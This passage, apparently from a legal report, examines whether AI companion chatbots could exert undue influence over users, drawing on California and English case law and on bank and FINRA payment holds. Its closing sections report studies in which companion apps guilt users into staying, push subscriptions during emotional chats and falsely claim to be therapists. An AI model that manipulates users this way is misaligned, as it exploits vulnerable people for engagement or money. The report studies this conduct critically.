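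The statute does not rank the factors. *Undue Influence Updated* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019), a training course for adult protective services staff, teaches that none has more weight than another and that a judge can find undue influence without all four. It is hard to see how a judge could do so without the fourth, since the definition itself requires inequity. English law does not require a claimant who proves undue influence directly to show that the deal was bad.

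In *Herren v. George S* (2025), the evidence was strong on every factor. George S. was a wealthy 86-year-old with severe dementia. In May 2024, while the daughter who managed his affairs was out of town, his other daughter let a lawyer named Jaime Herren into his home. Ms Herren brought a fee agreement, read him the first two pages, summarised the rest and pointed to where he should sign. He agreed to a $100,000 retainer, although Ms Herren later testified that she had authority only to ask for another meeting. The California Court of Appeal upheld a restraining order against her. The agreement to pay was itself a property right under California law, as ElderLawAnswers' *Restraining Order Against Trust and Estate Attorney Affirmed* explains, so the order did not depend on her having received the money.

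The definition does not mention any gain by the influencer. This weakens the psychiatrist Joe Simpson's objection that it is hard to see what a chatbot gets out of a user's decision. The California Courts Newsroom's *Financial Elder Abuse Does Not Require Economic Profit* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a wealth adviser's client saw her portfolio fall from about $2.6 million to $475,000. An appeal court held that the adviser could be liable for financial elder abuse although he had kept none of the money. Financial elder abuse has grounds besides undue influence, so the case supports the point only indirectly.

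The four factors apply only in probate cases and in claims of financial abuse against people aged 65 or over and younger dependent adults. According to Quinn and Heisler, courts still use the 1872 definition in contract disputes. A healthy 40-year-old user who wanted to undo a purchase would probably have to rely on that older law. The most useful case under it is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966).

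Mr Odorizzi was a schoolteacher whom police had arrested for homosexual activity, then a crime. The next day his superiors came to his home and pressed him to resign, and he signed. He was neither old nor mentally incapable. He later sued, and the court thought that undue influence fitted his case while duress, fraud, mistake and incapacity did not. As Quinn, Goldman and colleagues summarise it, the court looked for signs of excessive pressure:

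- discussion at an unusual time
- completion of the deal in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no outside advisers

A log with timestamps would show most of these signs. An unusual time is harder to identify when the user starts the conversation, since many people talk to a companion chatbot late at night because it is available then.

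Not every American definition would cover a truthful and affectionate agent. The Academy for Professional Excellence's *Legal Definitions of Undue Influence* quotes a definition from the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association that requires deception, force or coercion. California's list includes affection as a possible tactic, so it is much easier to apply to companion chatbots, perhaps too easy. Companies sell these chatbots' affection, so a judge who counted it as a tactic would find it in almost every conversation.

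### A checklist for social workers

Adult protective services are the public agencies that investigate suspected abuse of older and dependent adults. Their staff see more undue influence than anyone else, according to *Definition of Undue Influence* (2016), a presentation hosted by NAPSA, the agencies' national association. The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a form for these staff, with four groups of boxes that match the four factors in the statute.

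Staff can tick boxes for the client's vulnerability, including memory problems, dependence on others for help, grief or anxiety, and isolation. The boxes for the influencer's power include carers, professionals, landlords, "predatory" salespeople and anyone with access to the client's private information. Some of the 14 tactics listed need physical access, such as controlling food or moving into the client's home, but others could be carried out entirely by chat, such as repeated requests that benefit the influencer, pressure during periods of distress, and encouraging gifts. The last group of boxes covers outcomes, from lost money to suicidal thoughts.

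Staff then tick up to four summary boxes, one for each group. The form produces no score and sets no number of ticks at which staff must act. It suggests next steps, such as a capacity assessment or a call to the police or the client's bank. Quinn and Heisler call it a screening tool, not a diagnostic one.

Quinn, Goldman and colleagues had originally hoped for a rating system, perhaps with six to ten criteria, of which four to six would have to be present. They reviewed 25 court files, held focus groups, and read research on cults, hostages, domestic violence and con artists, in which they found similar patterns of vulnerability and control. But they chose the files because court investigators or researchers had already seen elements of undue influence in them. The files can therefore show which signs appear when staff suspect undue influence, but not how often the same signs appear in families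 where nothing is wrong, which the team would need to know to set a threshold.

Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) then built the tool. They held four focus groups with 33 adult protective services workers, had 15 staff try out a draft, and interviewed four experts on elder abuse and two administrators. These methods are a reasonable way to make a form that staff understand and will use, but they do not test whether two social workers would tick the same boxes for the same client, or whether the clients they flag are under undue influence.

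Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues reported in *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (2021) that no study had assessed the validity or reliability of this checklist or of any other formal tool for undue influence. They made the same criticism of the many lists of warning signs that courts and doctors use, because researchers had not established how common the signs are or which are necessary or sufficient. Adult protective services continued to use the checklist, which is a handout in the Academy for Professional Excellence's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023). Using it is defensible when a trained person visits the client before anyone acts, but it would be a weak basis for software that automatically scored users' conversations.

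### Conversation logs and predictability

A conversation log is more useful under the American tests than under the English presumption. In England, a log can help prove that the user trusted the agent, but whether a $2,000 payment calls for explanation depends partly on the user's income and savings, which the agent may never have learned. Under California's factors and Florida's active procurement test, the judge considers what the influencer did, and a log records much of that.

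The log can also help establish whether the influencer knew or should have known about the vulnerability, which is often hard to settle when both parties are people. If a user typed that his wife had died in March and that he could not sleep, the operator's system received that information before it offered him the lifetime plan.

A complete log can also hurt the user's case, because an American judge who searches it for tactics may find none. A user whose agent pushed hard therefore has a better case under California's factors, while one who only came to depend on a polite agent would probably do better under the English presumption, if the payment was large.

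The English test is also somewhat more predictable than California's four factors, because it excludes most ordinary purchases from the start. Section 15610.70 has no such cut-off, and two judges could weigh the same four factors differently without either making a legal error. The old definition, from 1872, was no clearer. In *People v. Brock* (2006), as Quinn and Heisler recount, a man had taken about $600,000 from a client with cognitive impairments who relied on him, and the court held that the definition was too vague to support a criminal conviction. *Carpenter* also took years to resolve. The probate court found undue influence a second time after McCain's ruling, and Owen (1974), in *In re Estate of Carpenter*, was still dealing with an appeal more than seven years after Mrs Carpenter died.

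California's carer statute is the most predictable of these rules because it relies on dates, payment and a dollar limit. An operator could check most of those facts before a sale, which it cannot do with "inequity" or "ordinary motives". Even so, Ms Robinson's relatives went to court in 2020, and at the end of 2023 the parties were still arguing about whether a free room counted as pay.

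## How banks flag and delay suspicious payments

A bank can become involved in undue influence between other people when it lends money or when it makes a payment for a customer. As a lender, it may take a guarantee or mortgage from a customer who is under someone's influence. It gains from that transaction and can lose its security if a court sets the transaction aside. When it makes a payment, it only sends the customer's money where the customer tells it to. English courts require lenders to take precautions against undue influence but require much less of banks making payments, so most of what banks do about suspicious payments comes from regulators' rules and the banks' own procedures.

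### When a lender must take precautions

The lender's duty comes from *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994). Mrs O'Brien signed a mortgage on the family home to secure the overdraft of a company in which only her husband had an interest. She did not read it, because he had told her it was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. The overdraft later passed £154,000. The bank had not lied to her, but it could enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000, because it should have seen the risk that her husband had misled her, and it had done nothing about that risk.

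A lender in this position is "put on inquiry", meaning that it knows enough that it must take steps against undue influence. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords made the test simple. A bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, whatever it knows about their marriage or how far she trusts him with money. The same applies to husbands, unmarried couples and anyone else whose relationship with the borrower is not commercial. Lord Nicholls mentioned an earlier case in which a junior employee, Miss Burch, had given an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft and a charge over her flat.

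The threshold for putting a bank on inquiry is much lower than the one for presuming undue influence. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not usually call for explanation as between the couple, but it always puts the bank on inquiry, because the bank can see from the documents that she takes on a debt and, on paper, gets nothing for it.

A joint loan is different because both borrowers appear to benefit. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1994), a husband pressed his wife into remortgaging their home so that he could buy shares. She proved undue influence, but the lender could still enforce the mortgage because it believed the couple wanted a second home. A lender is put on inquiry about a joint loan only if it knows the money is really for one of them.

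"Put on inquiry" is a misleading phrase, as Lord Nicholls admitted, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. He thought it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to find out whether a husband had pressured his wife. Many wives would be outraged by the questions, the legal costs would be high, and the answers would often be inconclusive. Instead, the bank must make sure that someone explains the transaction to her. Since *Etridge*, a bank that relies on a solicitor for this should do the following:

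1. Write directly to the wife, telling her that it needs a solicitor's confirmation that she has had the documents explained to her, and that she will not be able to dispute them afterwards.
2. Ask her to choose the solicitor. She may choose the one already acting for her husband.
3. Send the solicitor the financial details, including the purpose of the loan, the husband's existing debts and the terms of the new lending. If he will not allow this, the loan cannot go ahead.
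4. Tell the solicitor if it suspects that he has misled her or that she is not acting freely.
5. Wait for her reply and obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor should meet the wife in person without her husband. At a minimum, the solicitor should explain that she could lose her home or become bankrupt, tell her how much she could owe, discuss what she and her husband own, and make clear that the decision is hers. If the loan looks like a bad idea, the solicitor should say so, but the wife can still sign. The solicitor should stop acting for her only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

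Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* called this kind of advice a charade. Lord Nicholls agreed that its quality was the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, so he set out the minimum in detail. But he let banks assume that the solicitor had done the job properly unless they knew, or ought to have realised, otherwise. A wife who gets bad advice must generally sue her solicitor. Lord Bingham said the procedure should almost eliminate the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts, but only reduces the risk that he has coerced her. A wife who is afraid to refuse her husband may still sign after hearing an accurate explanation.

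These rules would rarely apply to a payment that an AI agent suggests. If the retired man borrowed $20,000 to invest on his companion's recommendation, the loan would not put the bank on inquiry under *Etridge*, because he would be borrowing for himself rather than guaranteeing someone else's debt. The rule's design is more useful than its scope, because a clerk can recognise the trigger and follow a standard response without the bank having to judge how much one person trusts another.

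### Mixed loans in *Waller-Edwards*

The UK Supreme Court widened the lender's duty in *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in late 2011. She owned a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings and a pension of £7,000 a year. He persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for a house he was still building, which already secured one of his debts.

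In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house. The bank understood that most of the loan would pay off the existing mortgage and buy another home for the two of them. It knew that £39,500 would clear Mr Bishop's car loan and credit card, because it had made this a condition of the loan. It did not know that £142,000 of the £384,000 it advanced would go to his former wife as a divorce payment. Mr Bishop moved out in 2014, and his partner could not afford the mortgage on her pension. In 2021 the bank went to court for possession of the house.

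The trial judge found that Mr Bishop had used undue influence to get her into all of these transactions. This finding did not defeat the bank's claim, because the judge decided that the bank had not been put on inquiry. Only about 10% of the loan had gone to Mr Bishop's own debts, so the judge treated it as a joint loan. The Court of Appeal agreed that a court should look at a mixed loan as a whole and decide, as a matter of fact and degree, whose purposes it served.

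The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. Lady Simler held that a lender is put on inquiry whenever, on the face of the transaction, more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays off one borrower's debts. The £39,500 was plainly not trivial. She reasoned that a lender must take either all of the *Etridge* steps or none, so it made no sense for the trigger to be a matter of degree. It did not matter whether Ms Waller-Edwards had benefited from using Mr Bishop's car, because she had taken on a debt that was not hers and received nothing in return.

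The bank's lawyer argued that the new rule would burden lenders and many borrowers, but offered no evidence. The Court of Appeal had worried that people would argue about which sums were trivial. Lady Simler replied that a test of "fact and degree" would cause at least as much argument. Her answer is convincing, because a lender processing thousands of applications can see whose debt it is paying off but cannot tell who drives the car. The court allowed the appeal and left the remedy to the parties or, if they could not agree, possibly to the county court.

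Lady Simler also distinguished this fixed procedure from red flags, which are signs in a customer's behaviour or payments that a bank treats as a reason to look further. Red flags require judgment and sometimes inquiry, and a lender that has followed every *Etridge* step still cannot ignore evidence of a higher risk. The trial judge had found no red flags in this case, although Ms Waller-Edwards lost a mortgage-free home and all her savings, so even a ruinous case of undue influence may look ordinary to the lender.

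### Payments the customer has authorised

A bank that only carries out a payment has a different duty, which the Supreme Court explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). In 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping the authorities investigate a fraud and needed to move their savings to keep the money safe. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed it. She never recovered the money, and she sued Barclays for failing to stop the payments.

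Her case relied on the *Quincecare* duty, named after an earlier case. If a director tells a company's bank to pay out the company's money, and the bank has reasonable grounds to think the director is defrauding the company, the bank should not pay without checking. The Court of Appeal thought a similar duty might protect an individual whom a fraudster had tricked into ordering the payment herself.

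Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed. A dishonest director has no authority to defraud the company, so the bank has a reason to check whether the order is really the company's. When the account holder gives a clear order in person, there is no such doubt, and the bank must carry it out promptly without considering whether the payment is wise. He thought Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks bear the losses from this kind of fraud. The ruling left Mrs Philipp with a narrower possible claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

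*Philipp* concerned fraud, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to undue influence. If a bank has no general duty to refuse a payment that a customer was tricked into making, it is unlikely to have one when every message the customer received was true. The retired man could not recover his $2,000 from his bank just by showing that it had noticed he was lonely and the payment was unusual. Under the ruling, a bank may still delay or refuse a payment where legislation or its contract with the customer allows it.

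### What banks treat as red flags

In the United States, the main official list of red flags is in a June 2022 advisory on elder financial exploitation. It comes from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious activity from banks and other financial businesses. Elder financial exploitation is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property, and FinCEN generally defines an older person as someone aged 60 or over.

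Some of the advisory's red flags concern behaviour. A customer may seem frightened or submissive, take instructions from someone on the phone during a transaction, or mention an online friend or romantic partner who wants them to receive and forward money. A carer may refuse to let the customer speak. Others concern the account, such as sudden large withdrawals, bulk purchases of gift cards, or a customer closing a savings account without regard to the penalty. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation* gives the example of an unexpected, large wire transfer from an account with no history of similar payments.

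These signs resemble the two facts that raise the presumption of undue influence. But a bank uses them only as a reason to look more closely, so it can act on weaker evidence than a court would need.

FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, published in 2024, analysed the reports that followed the advisory. In the year to June 15, 2023, 4,472 financial institutions filed 155,415 reports covering about $27 billion in suspicious activity. Banks filed 72% of them, and two banks filed a third, which probably reflects their size and reporting practices as well as the amount of exploitation among their customers. Filings averaged about 13,000 a month that year and 15,993 a month between June 2023 and January 2024. FinCEN had earlier counted about 2,000 reports a month in 2013 and nearly 7,500 in August 2019. Banks' growing awareness could account for part of the rise.

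FinCEN divided the reports into scams by strangers and theft by people the victim knew and trusted:

| | Scams by strangers | Theft by trusted people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | About 80% | About 20% |
| Average suspicious amount | $129,483 | $98,863 |
| Median suspicious amount | $33,499 | $23,762 |
| Most frequently reported | Account takeover | Adult children as perpetrators, in nearly 40% of cases |

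Only part of this activity could involve undue influence. Most of the scam reports mentioned account takeover, in which a criminal gets into the account and moves the money without the victim making any decision that could be influenced. The theft category is closer to undue influence because it involves trusted people, but it also includes children who forged cheques or used a parent's card. FinCEN warns that this kind of theft often goes undetected and that the 80–20 split does not show that scams are more common than theft.

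A companion chatbot fits neither category well, because the company behind it is a stranger to the bank, but the user may talk to the chatbot more than to anyone else. A bank whose software treats any well-known merchant as low risk will overlook a relationship that matters a great deal to the customer.

National estimates of the losses vary widely. AARP, an American organisation for older people, put the annual cost at about $28.3 billion in a 2023 report that FinCEN cites. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission estimated that fraud cost older Americans about $81.5 billion in 2024, after allowing for unreported fraud. In 2025, the FBI received reports of more than $7.7 billion in losses from people over 60. The two larger figures depend heavily on assumptions about unreported losses, which the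 FBI figure leaves out.

### Powers to delay a payment

Spotting a red flag helps less if the bank has to send the money immediately. In the United States, the best-developed rules on delay apply to brokerage firms, which hold many people's retirement savings. FINRA, which regulates these firms, adopted Rule 2165 to let them delay a withdrawal when they reasonably believe someone is financially exploiting a customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. Its definition of exploitation includes getting control of a person's money through undue influence, so a firm can delay a withdrawal even if it doesn't suspect that anyone lied to the customer.

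In March 2022, FINRA extended the rule to sales and purchases of securities and lengthened the maximum hold from 25 to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. Firms can use the last 30 business days only if they have reported the matter to a state regulator or agency, or to a court. The rule permits firms to hold a suspicious payment and protects them when they do, but it does not require them to.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) asked in January for comments on further changes, including a shorter hold for customers of any age. On August 13, FINRA (2026) filed a revised version with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve it. The new Rule 2166 would let a firm delay a payment for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believed fraud was involved. The January version proposed five business days, but firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate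 and reach the customer. The filing would also extend the maximum hold under Rule 2165 to 145 business days, close to seven months. The proposals were open for comment until September 30, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*.

Some industry groups objected to long freezes. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, told FINRA that firms should be able to intervene without imposing "months-long freezes" on investors who had done nothing wrong. The National Adult Protective Services Association argued for longer holds because investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year. A hold of 55 days, or even 145, may therefore end long before anyone knows whether the suspicion was right. Under the proposal, a firm could use the extra time only if it kept asking the authority for an answer and still reasonably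 believed that the exploitation was continuing.

Congress has considered similar powers for mutual funds. InvestmentNews reported that the Senate had unanimously passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which would let funds pause redemptions.

UK banks normally have to deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them take until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the bank needs from them, unless the law forbids this.

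If a companion chatbot truthfully and affectionately encouraged the retired man to give away his savings, a UK bank might be unable to delay the payment because it would have no grounds to suspect dishonesty. Under FINRA's current rule, a brokerage firm could hold the payment if it reasonably believed the operator was using undue influence to get control of his money. The proposed Rule 2166 would also cover younger users, but only for suspected fraud.

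### One payment from alert to decision

Suppose the retired man is 78 and keeps his savings with an American brokerage. His companion chatbot has recommended an investment company, and he asks the brokerage to sell some of his funds and send that company $60,000.

The firm's software flags the order because he has never paid this company and normally withdraws only about $1,500 a month. The software has data on his age, the amount and the recipient, but it has no access to his conversations with the chatbot.

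A bank employee calls the customer and asks what the payment is for, how he heard about the company, and whether anyone has told him what to say. He says a friend recommended it, but when she asks who the friend is, he hesitates and changes his story. FinCEN's reports similarly describe victims who seem nervous and cannot give a consistent reason for a payment. A customer who is embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot could behave the same way, so the employee needs to ask specifically about apps and online companions.

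**Trusted contact.** The firm then calls his daughter, whom he named as his trusted contact when he opened the account. The firm may talk to her if it suspects exploitation, but she has no power to cancel the payment or manage his money. She may know that he has become secretive, or that he planned the investment months ago. The firm should not call her if it suspects her of the exploitation. Adult children are the relatives banks most often report. In a 2024 survey reported by InvestmentNews, 42% of investors had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Nearly half of the rest said they would be willing to name one if asked. FINRA has proposed letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact".

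His daughter has never heard of the company, and the firm can find no sign that the company is registered to sell investments. The firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting him, so it holds the payment for up to 15 business days. It must tell him and his daughter about the hold, and the reason for it, within two business days. It also starts an internal review and can extend the hold by 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion.

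The firm files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, ticks the box for elder financial exploitation and describes the red flags. The law keeps such reports confidential, so the firm cannot tell the customer about it. The firm also reports the case to adult protective services, whose staff can visit him at home. This second report lets the firm extend the hold by another 30 business days.

If the company turns out to be genuine and the customer can explain why he wants the investment, the firm should release the money. If investigators find a fraud, they may persuade him to cancel, or a court may order the firm not to pay. The hardest case is an inconclusive investigation, because the protection of Rule 2165 runs out after 55 business days and the firm must then decide whether to carry out an order that the customer still wants but the firm still distrusts.

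Probably none of this would happen if he spent $2,000 on the lifetime plan. He would pay a well-known app by credit card, the card company would see a single purchase within his limit, and no employee would look at it.

### How well flags and holds work

There is little evidence on how much money these measures save. FinCEN's $27 billion combines completed and attempted payments, so it is not a total of either losses or losses prevented. FinCEN also warns that the figure may include duplicates, typing errors and transfers between a customer's own accounts. FinCEN did not follow up the reports to find out how many of the customers were really victims, so its analysis cannot show how often banks raise false alarms.

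False alarms can harm customers even if the bank eventually pays. Someone who wants to buy a house or help a grandchild may miss a deadline and have to explain a private decision to a stranger. Lord Nicholls expected some wives to be outraged by a solicitor's questions for the same reason. The error rate matters much more for a hold of 10 or 145 business days than for a phone call, and FINRA's proposal would make each mistake more harmful but give firms more time to discover it.

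Contact with bank staff seems to help detect exploitation. FinCEN believes that employees would catch more of it if more transactions took place in person, and it found that perpetrators mostly avoid employees by using digital payments, peer-to-peer transfers and cash machines. This is plausible, though FinCEN's evidence comes from cases in which someone became suspicious. Payments through AI agents reduce contact with staff further. A user may agree to a purchase in the same conversation where the agent recommended it, with no teller to notice that they look frightened and no call to a relative.

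Customers who insist on paying are harder to protect. Mrs Philipp confirmed both transfers by telephone because she believed the fraudster. A bank learns little by asking "Are you sure?" when the customer trusts the other party more than the bank. A hold gives the customer time to talk to somebody else, but the retired man would still talk to his companion every evening during the hold.

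## Establishing that a user trusts or depends on an AI agent

People often buy from companies without confiding in them, so a user who sues an operator must show that their relationship with its agent went beyond an ordinary sale. English judges faced a similar problem in two cases in which a bank manager visited a customer at home to get a mortgage signed. The customer in *Bundy* convinced the court that the bank had become his trusted adviser, but the customer in *Morgan* did not.

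### What made the difference between *Bundy* and *Morgan*

Herbert Bundy, the customer in the Court of Appeal case *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), was an elderly farmer whose only asset was a house worth about £10,000. He and his son Michael had banked at the same Salisbury branch for many years. In May 1969 an assistant manager asked him to secure more of the debts of Michael's company. The assistant manager left the papers with him overnight, and Mr Bundy's solicitor advised him that £5,000 was the most he could put into the business.

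That December a new assistant manager, Mr Head, came to the house with Michael, bringing forms he had already filled in. The forms would raise the total charge on the house to £11,000, more than it was worth. Mr Bundy asked what the company was doing wrong, Mr Head gave his opinion, and Mr Bundy signed on the spot. The company stopped trading five months later, and the bank eventually went to court to evict Mr Bundy.

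Sir Eric Sachs gave the main judgment in Mr Bundy's favour. He said that confidential relationships often have three features: one person relies on another's advice, the other knows this, and the other stands to gain from the transaction. The relationship must also have a quality he called "confidentiality", which he thought impossible to define but which goes beyond the confidence that honest businesspeople have in each other. Mr Head admitted in cross-examination that Mr Bundy "relied on me implicitly to advise him about the transaction", which made reliance easy to prove. To find confidentiality, Sachs relied partly on the family's long history with the branch.

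Mr Head had never met Mr Bundy before that visit, yet Mr Bundy testified that he had always trusted Mr Head. Sachs reasoned that Mr Head had inherited the trust earlier managers had earned. Sachs also considered what the bank as a whole knew, including facts Mr Head had not personally learned. On this reasoning, an operator that replaced the model behind a companion chatbot could not easily claim that the new model had no history with the user.

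In the House of Lords case *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985), Janet Morgan, a customer of the bank, was about to lose her home because she and her husband had fallen behind on their mortgage. The bank agreed to lend £14,500 for about five weeks to pay off the building society, secured by a new mortgage. The branch manager, Mr Barrow, came to the house for her signature and talked to her for about five minutes. She doubted her husband's business ability and told Mr Barrow that the mortgage must not secure his business debts. He assured her that it would not. The document had no such limit, although the bank never intended to use it for anything except this loan.

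The appeal judges found that Mrs Morgan had relied on the bank manager's advice and ruled for her. But in the House of Lords, Lord Scarman agreed with the trial judge that the relationship had never gone beyond the normal one between banker and customer.

In both cases, the manager was honest, the bank wanted the security, and the customer had no independent advice about the disputed mortgage. The cases differ most clearly in what the customers asked. Mr Bundy asked whether his son's company was sound, which largely determined whether he should sign. Mrs Morgan had already decided what she wanted and asked what the document covered.

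Their histories with the banks also differed. Mr Barrow had called at the Morgans' house at least six times to collect money Mr Morgan owed. In 1977 Mrs Morgan had taken legal advice on an earlier mortgage and made the bank accept a limit of £6,000, so she was used to protecting her own interests against the bank.

Sachs made much the same distinction. A bank that explains a guarantee's legal effect and the sums involved is doing ordinary business, but one that advises on whether the transaction is wise may be entering a confidential relationship. A user who asks a chatbot what the lifetime plan includes is in a position like Mrs Morgan's, while one who asks whether he should buy it is closer to Mr Bundy's, although his question would not by itself prove a confidential relationship.

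Judges can disagree about whether one party trusted or depended on another. Lord Justice Cairns admitted some doubt in *Bundy* before he agreed with Sachs, and the courts in *Morgan* reached opposite conclusions about a conversation whose content nobody disputed.

### Signs of trust in an agent's records

By the time of the trial, Mr Bundy remembered very little, and his case depended heavily on Mr Head's answer in cross-examination. A user suing an operator would have no bank manager to question, but the agent's records could supply similar evidence. California's four factors cover some of the same facts, but here those facts matter only for showing that the user trusted or depended on the agent when they paid.

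| Sign | What the records could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency of use | Daily conversations over many months | People also use search engines every day |
| Intimate disclosure | Secrets, grief, health or money worries | Some people confide in software because they do not think of it as a person |
| Advice followed without checking | The user acts on suggestions soon after receiving them | The user may have checked elsewhere |
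| Control over accounts | Stored cards, spending permissions, access to bank data | The user may have set strict limits |
| Isolation from other advisers | The user consults nobody else, or the agent discourages it | The log omits conversations with family and friends |
| Claims of expertise or affection | The agent poses as a therapist, or professes love | The user may treat it as a game |

The best sign of trust or dependence is probably a habit of following advice without checking it. Mr Bundy said of his meeting with the bank, "I simply sat back and did what they said." Suppose the retired man's companion had recommended a new electricity supplier in March and a savings account in June, and he had followed each suggestion within the hour. A court could reasonably infer that he also relied on it when it recommended the $2,000 lifetime plan. If he had talked to it only about his late wife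 and his garden, the operator would be helped by Lord Hobhouse's point that a person can trust someone in some matters but not in others.

Isolation and control over accounts both have parallels in the older cases. Miss Allcard's sisterhood forbade her to seek outside advice without permission, and Mrs Osborn could draw on Mr Pritler's current account. But a user can give an agent a lot of control without trusting it much. For example, someone who tells a shopping agent to buy one brand of coffee when the price falls below $10 lets it use a credit card but gives it almost no discretion.

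Length of use is the weakest of the six signs on its own. It matters more when the operator has learned about the user's life in detail from the conversations, as the Salisbury branch had learned about the Bundys over years of banking.

Claims of expertise or affection are evidence of what the operator encouraged, which may differ from what the user believed. Sachs thought it would be odd if a bank could take pride in being a customer's trusted adviser but avoid the duty that came with it. The same argument applies to companies that advertise companionship. The law professor Clare Huntington says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, "When you build for trust, you inherit duties of care."

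Some users may depend on a companion without trusting its judgement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if their conversations stopped. Other users have described guilt at the thought of deleting or neglecting theirs. The paper presents its account of how companions cause harm as a set of hypotheses, and people who post about a chatbot online may be unusually attached to it. Still, a user like this might pay to keep a companion running without asking for its advice. Such dependence fits the "ascendancy" part of the definition of a confidential relationship better than the part about reliance, so a court that looked only for advice would miss it.

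### Studies of attachment and emotional appeals

The most detailed experiments concern what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tested six companion apps with GPT-4o playing the user, which exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or implying that they could not leave without permission.

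The proportion of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none.

An experiment then tested whether such replies work on people. In it, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. All five kept people chatting for longer. After the most effective, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," people sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. This is the source of the paper's claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement by up to 14 times.

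That figure makes the behaviour sound more alarming than it was. People who received the most effective message stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16, and the experiment involved no spending. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they were leaving in about three quarters of them. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not.

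In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, De Freitas and colleagues varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye and found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. The message does not need a relationship of trust if it works on someone who met the companion five minutes ago. A user who kept chatting after such messages would therefore have evidence of the operator's tactics, but not much evidence of their own dependence. The researchers accept that appeals to guilt could have more effect in much longer relationships, which they did not study.

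In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated it. When the companion pretended to grab the user by the arm, the average intention to stop using the app was 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic, scored 43, which was not significantly different from neutral. Since this tactic did little to put people off the app, an operator could not safely treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its users were acting freely.

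Tests by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, lasted longer. For a report published in 2026, testers posed as three vulnerable users over six weeks, in sessions of about 30 minutes, using a different app for each user.

When "Mark" used Replika, it moved from friendship to flirtation and imaginary dates without an explicit request. It gave more points for longer messages and prompted him to subscribe more often when the conversation was emotional or sexual. "Maya" described domestic abuse to a Character.AI character that called itself a therapist. The character alternately claimed and denied being a professional, and promised to keep her secrets, although a notice below the text box identified it as an AI. Snapchat's My AI refused to flirt with "Anna", who posed as a minor, and directed her to trusted adults and professional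 help.

These tests show that outsiders without access to the operator's internal records can observe whether an agent claims expertise or affection. They do not show that anyone became dependent, because the testers were only pretending to be vulnerable. They also cannot fully separate the app's effect from the persona's, since Anna never tried Replika and Mark never tried My AI.

Surveys can help show how common signs of trust or dependence are. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that 72% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots and about a third saw them as a source of friendship or emotional support, according to figures cited by Columbia University. Only 12% had told an AI things they would not tell family or friends. These figures may not apply to older adults with savings, but they suggest that far more people use chatbots than confide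 in them.

Loneliness does little to show which users depend on an AI product when most of them are lonely. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 1,006 student Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness, compared with 53% of American college students generally.

None of these studies measured how often people follow an agent's financial advice without checking it. That would be the most useful evidence for a claim modelled on *Bundy*.

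### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

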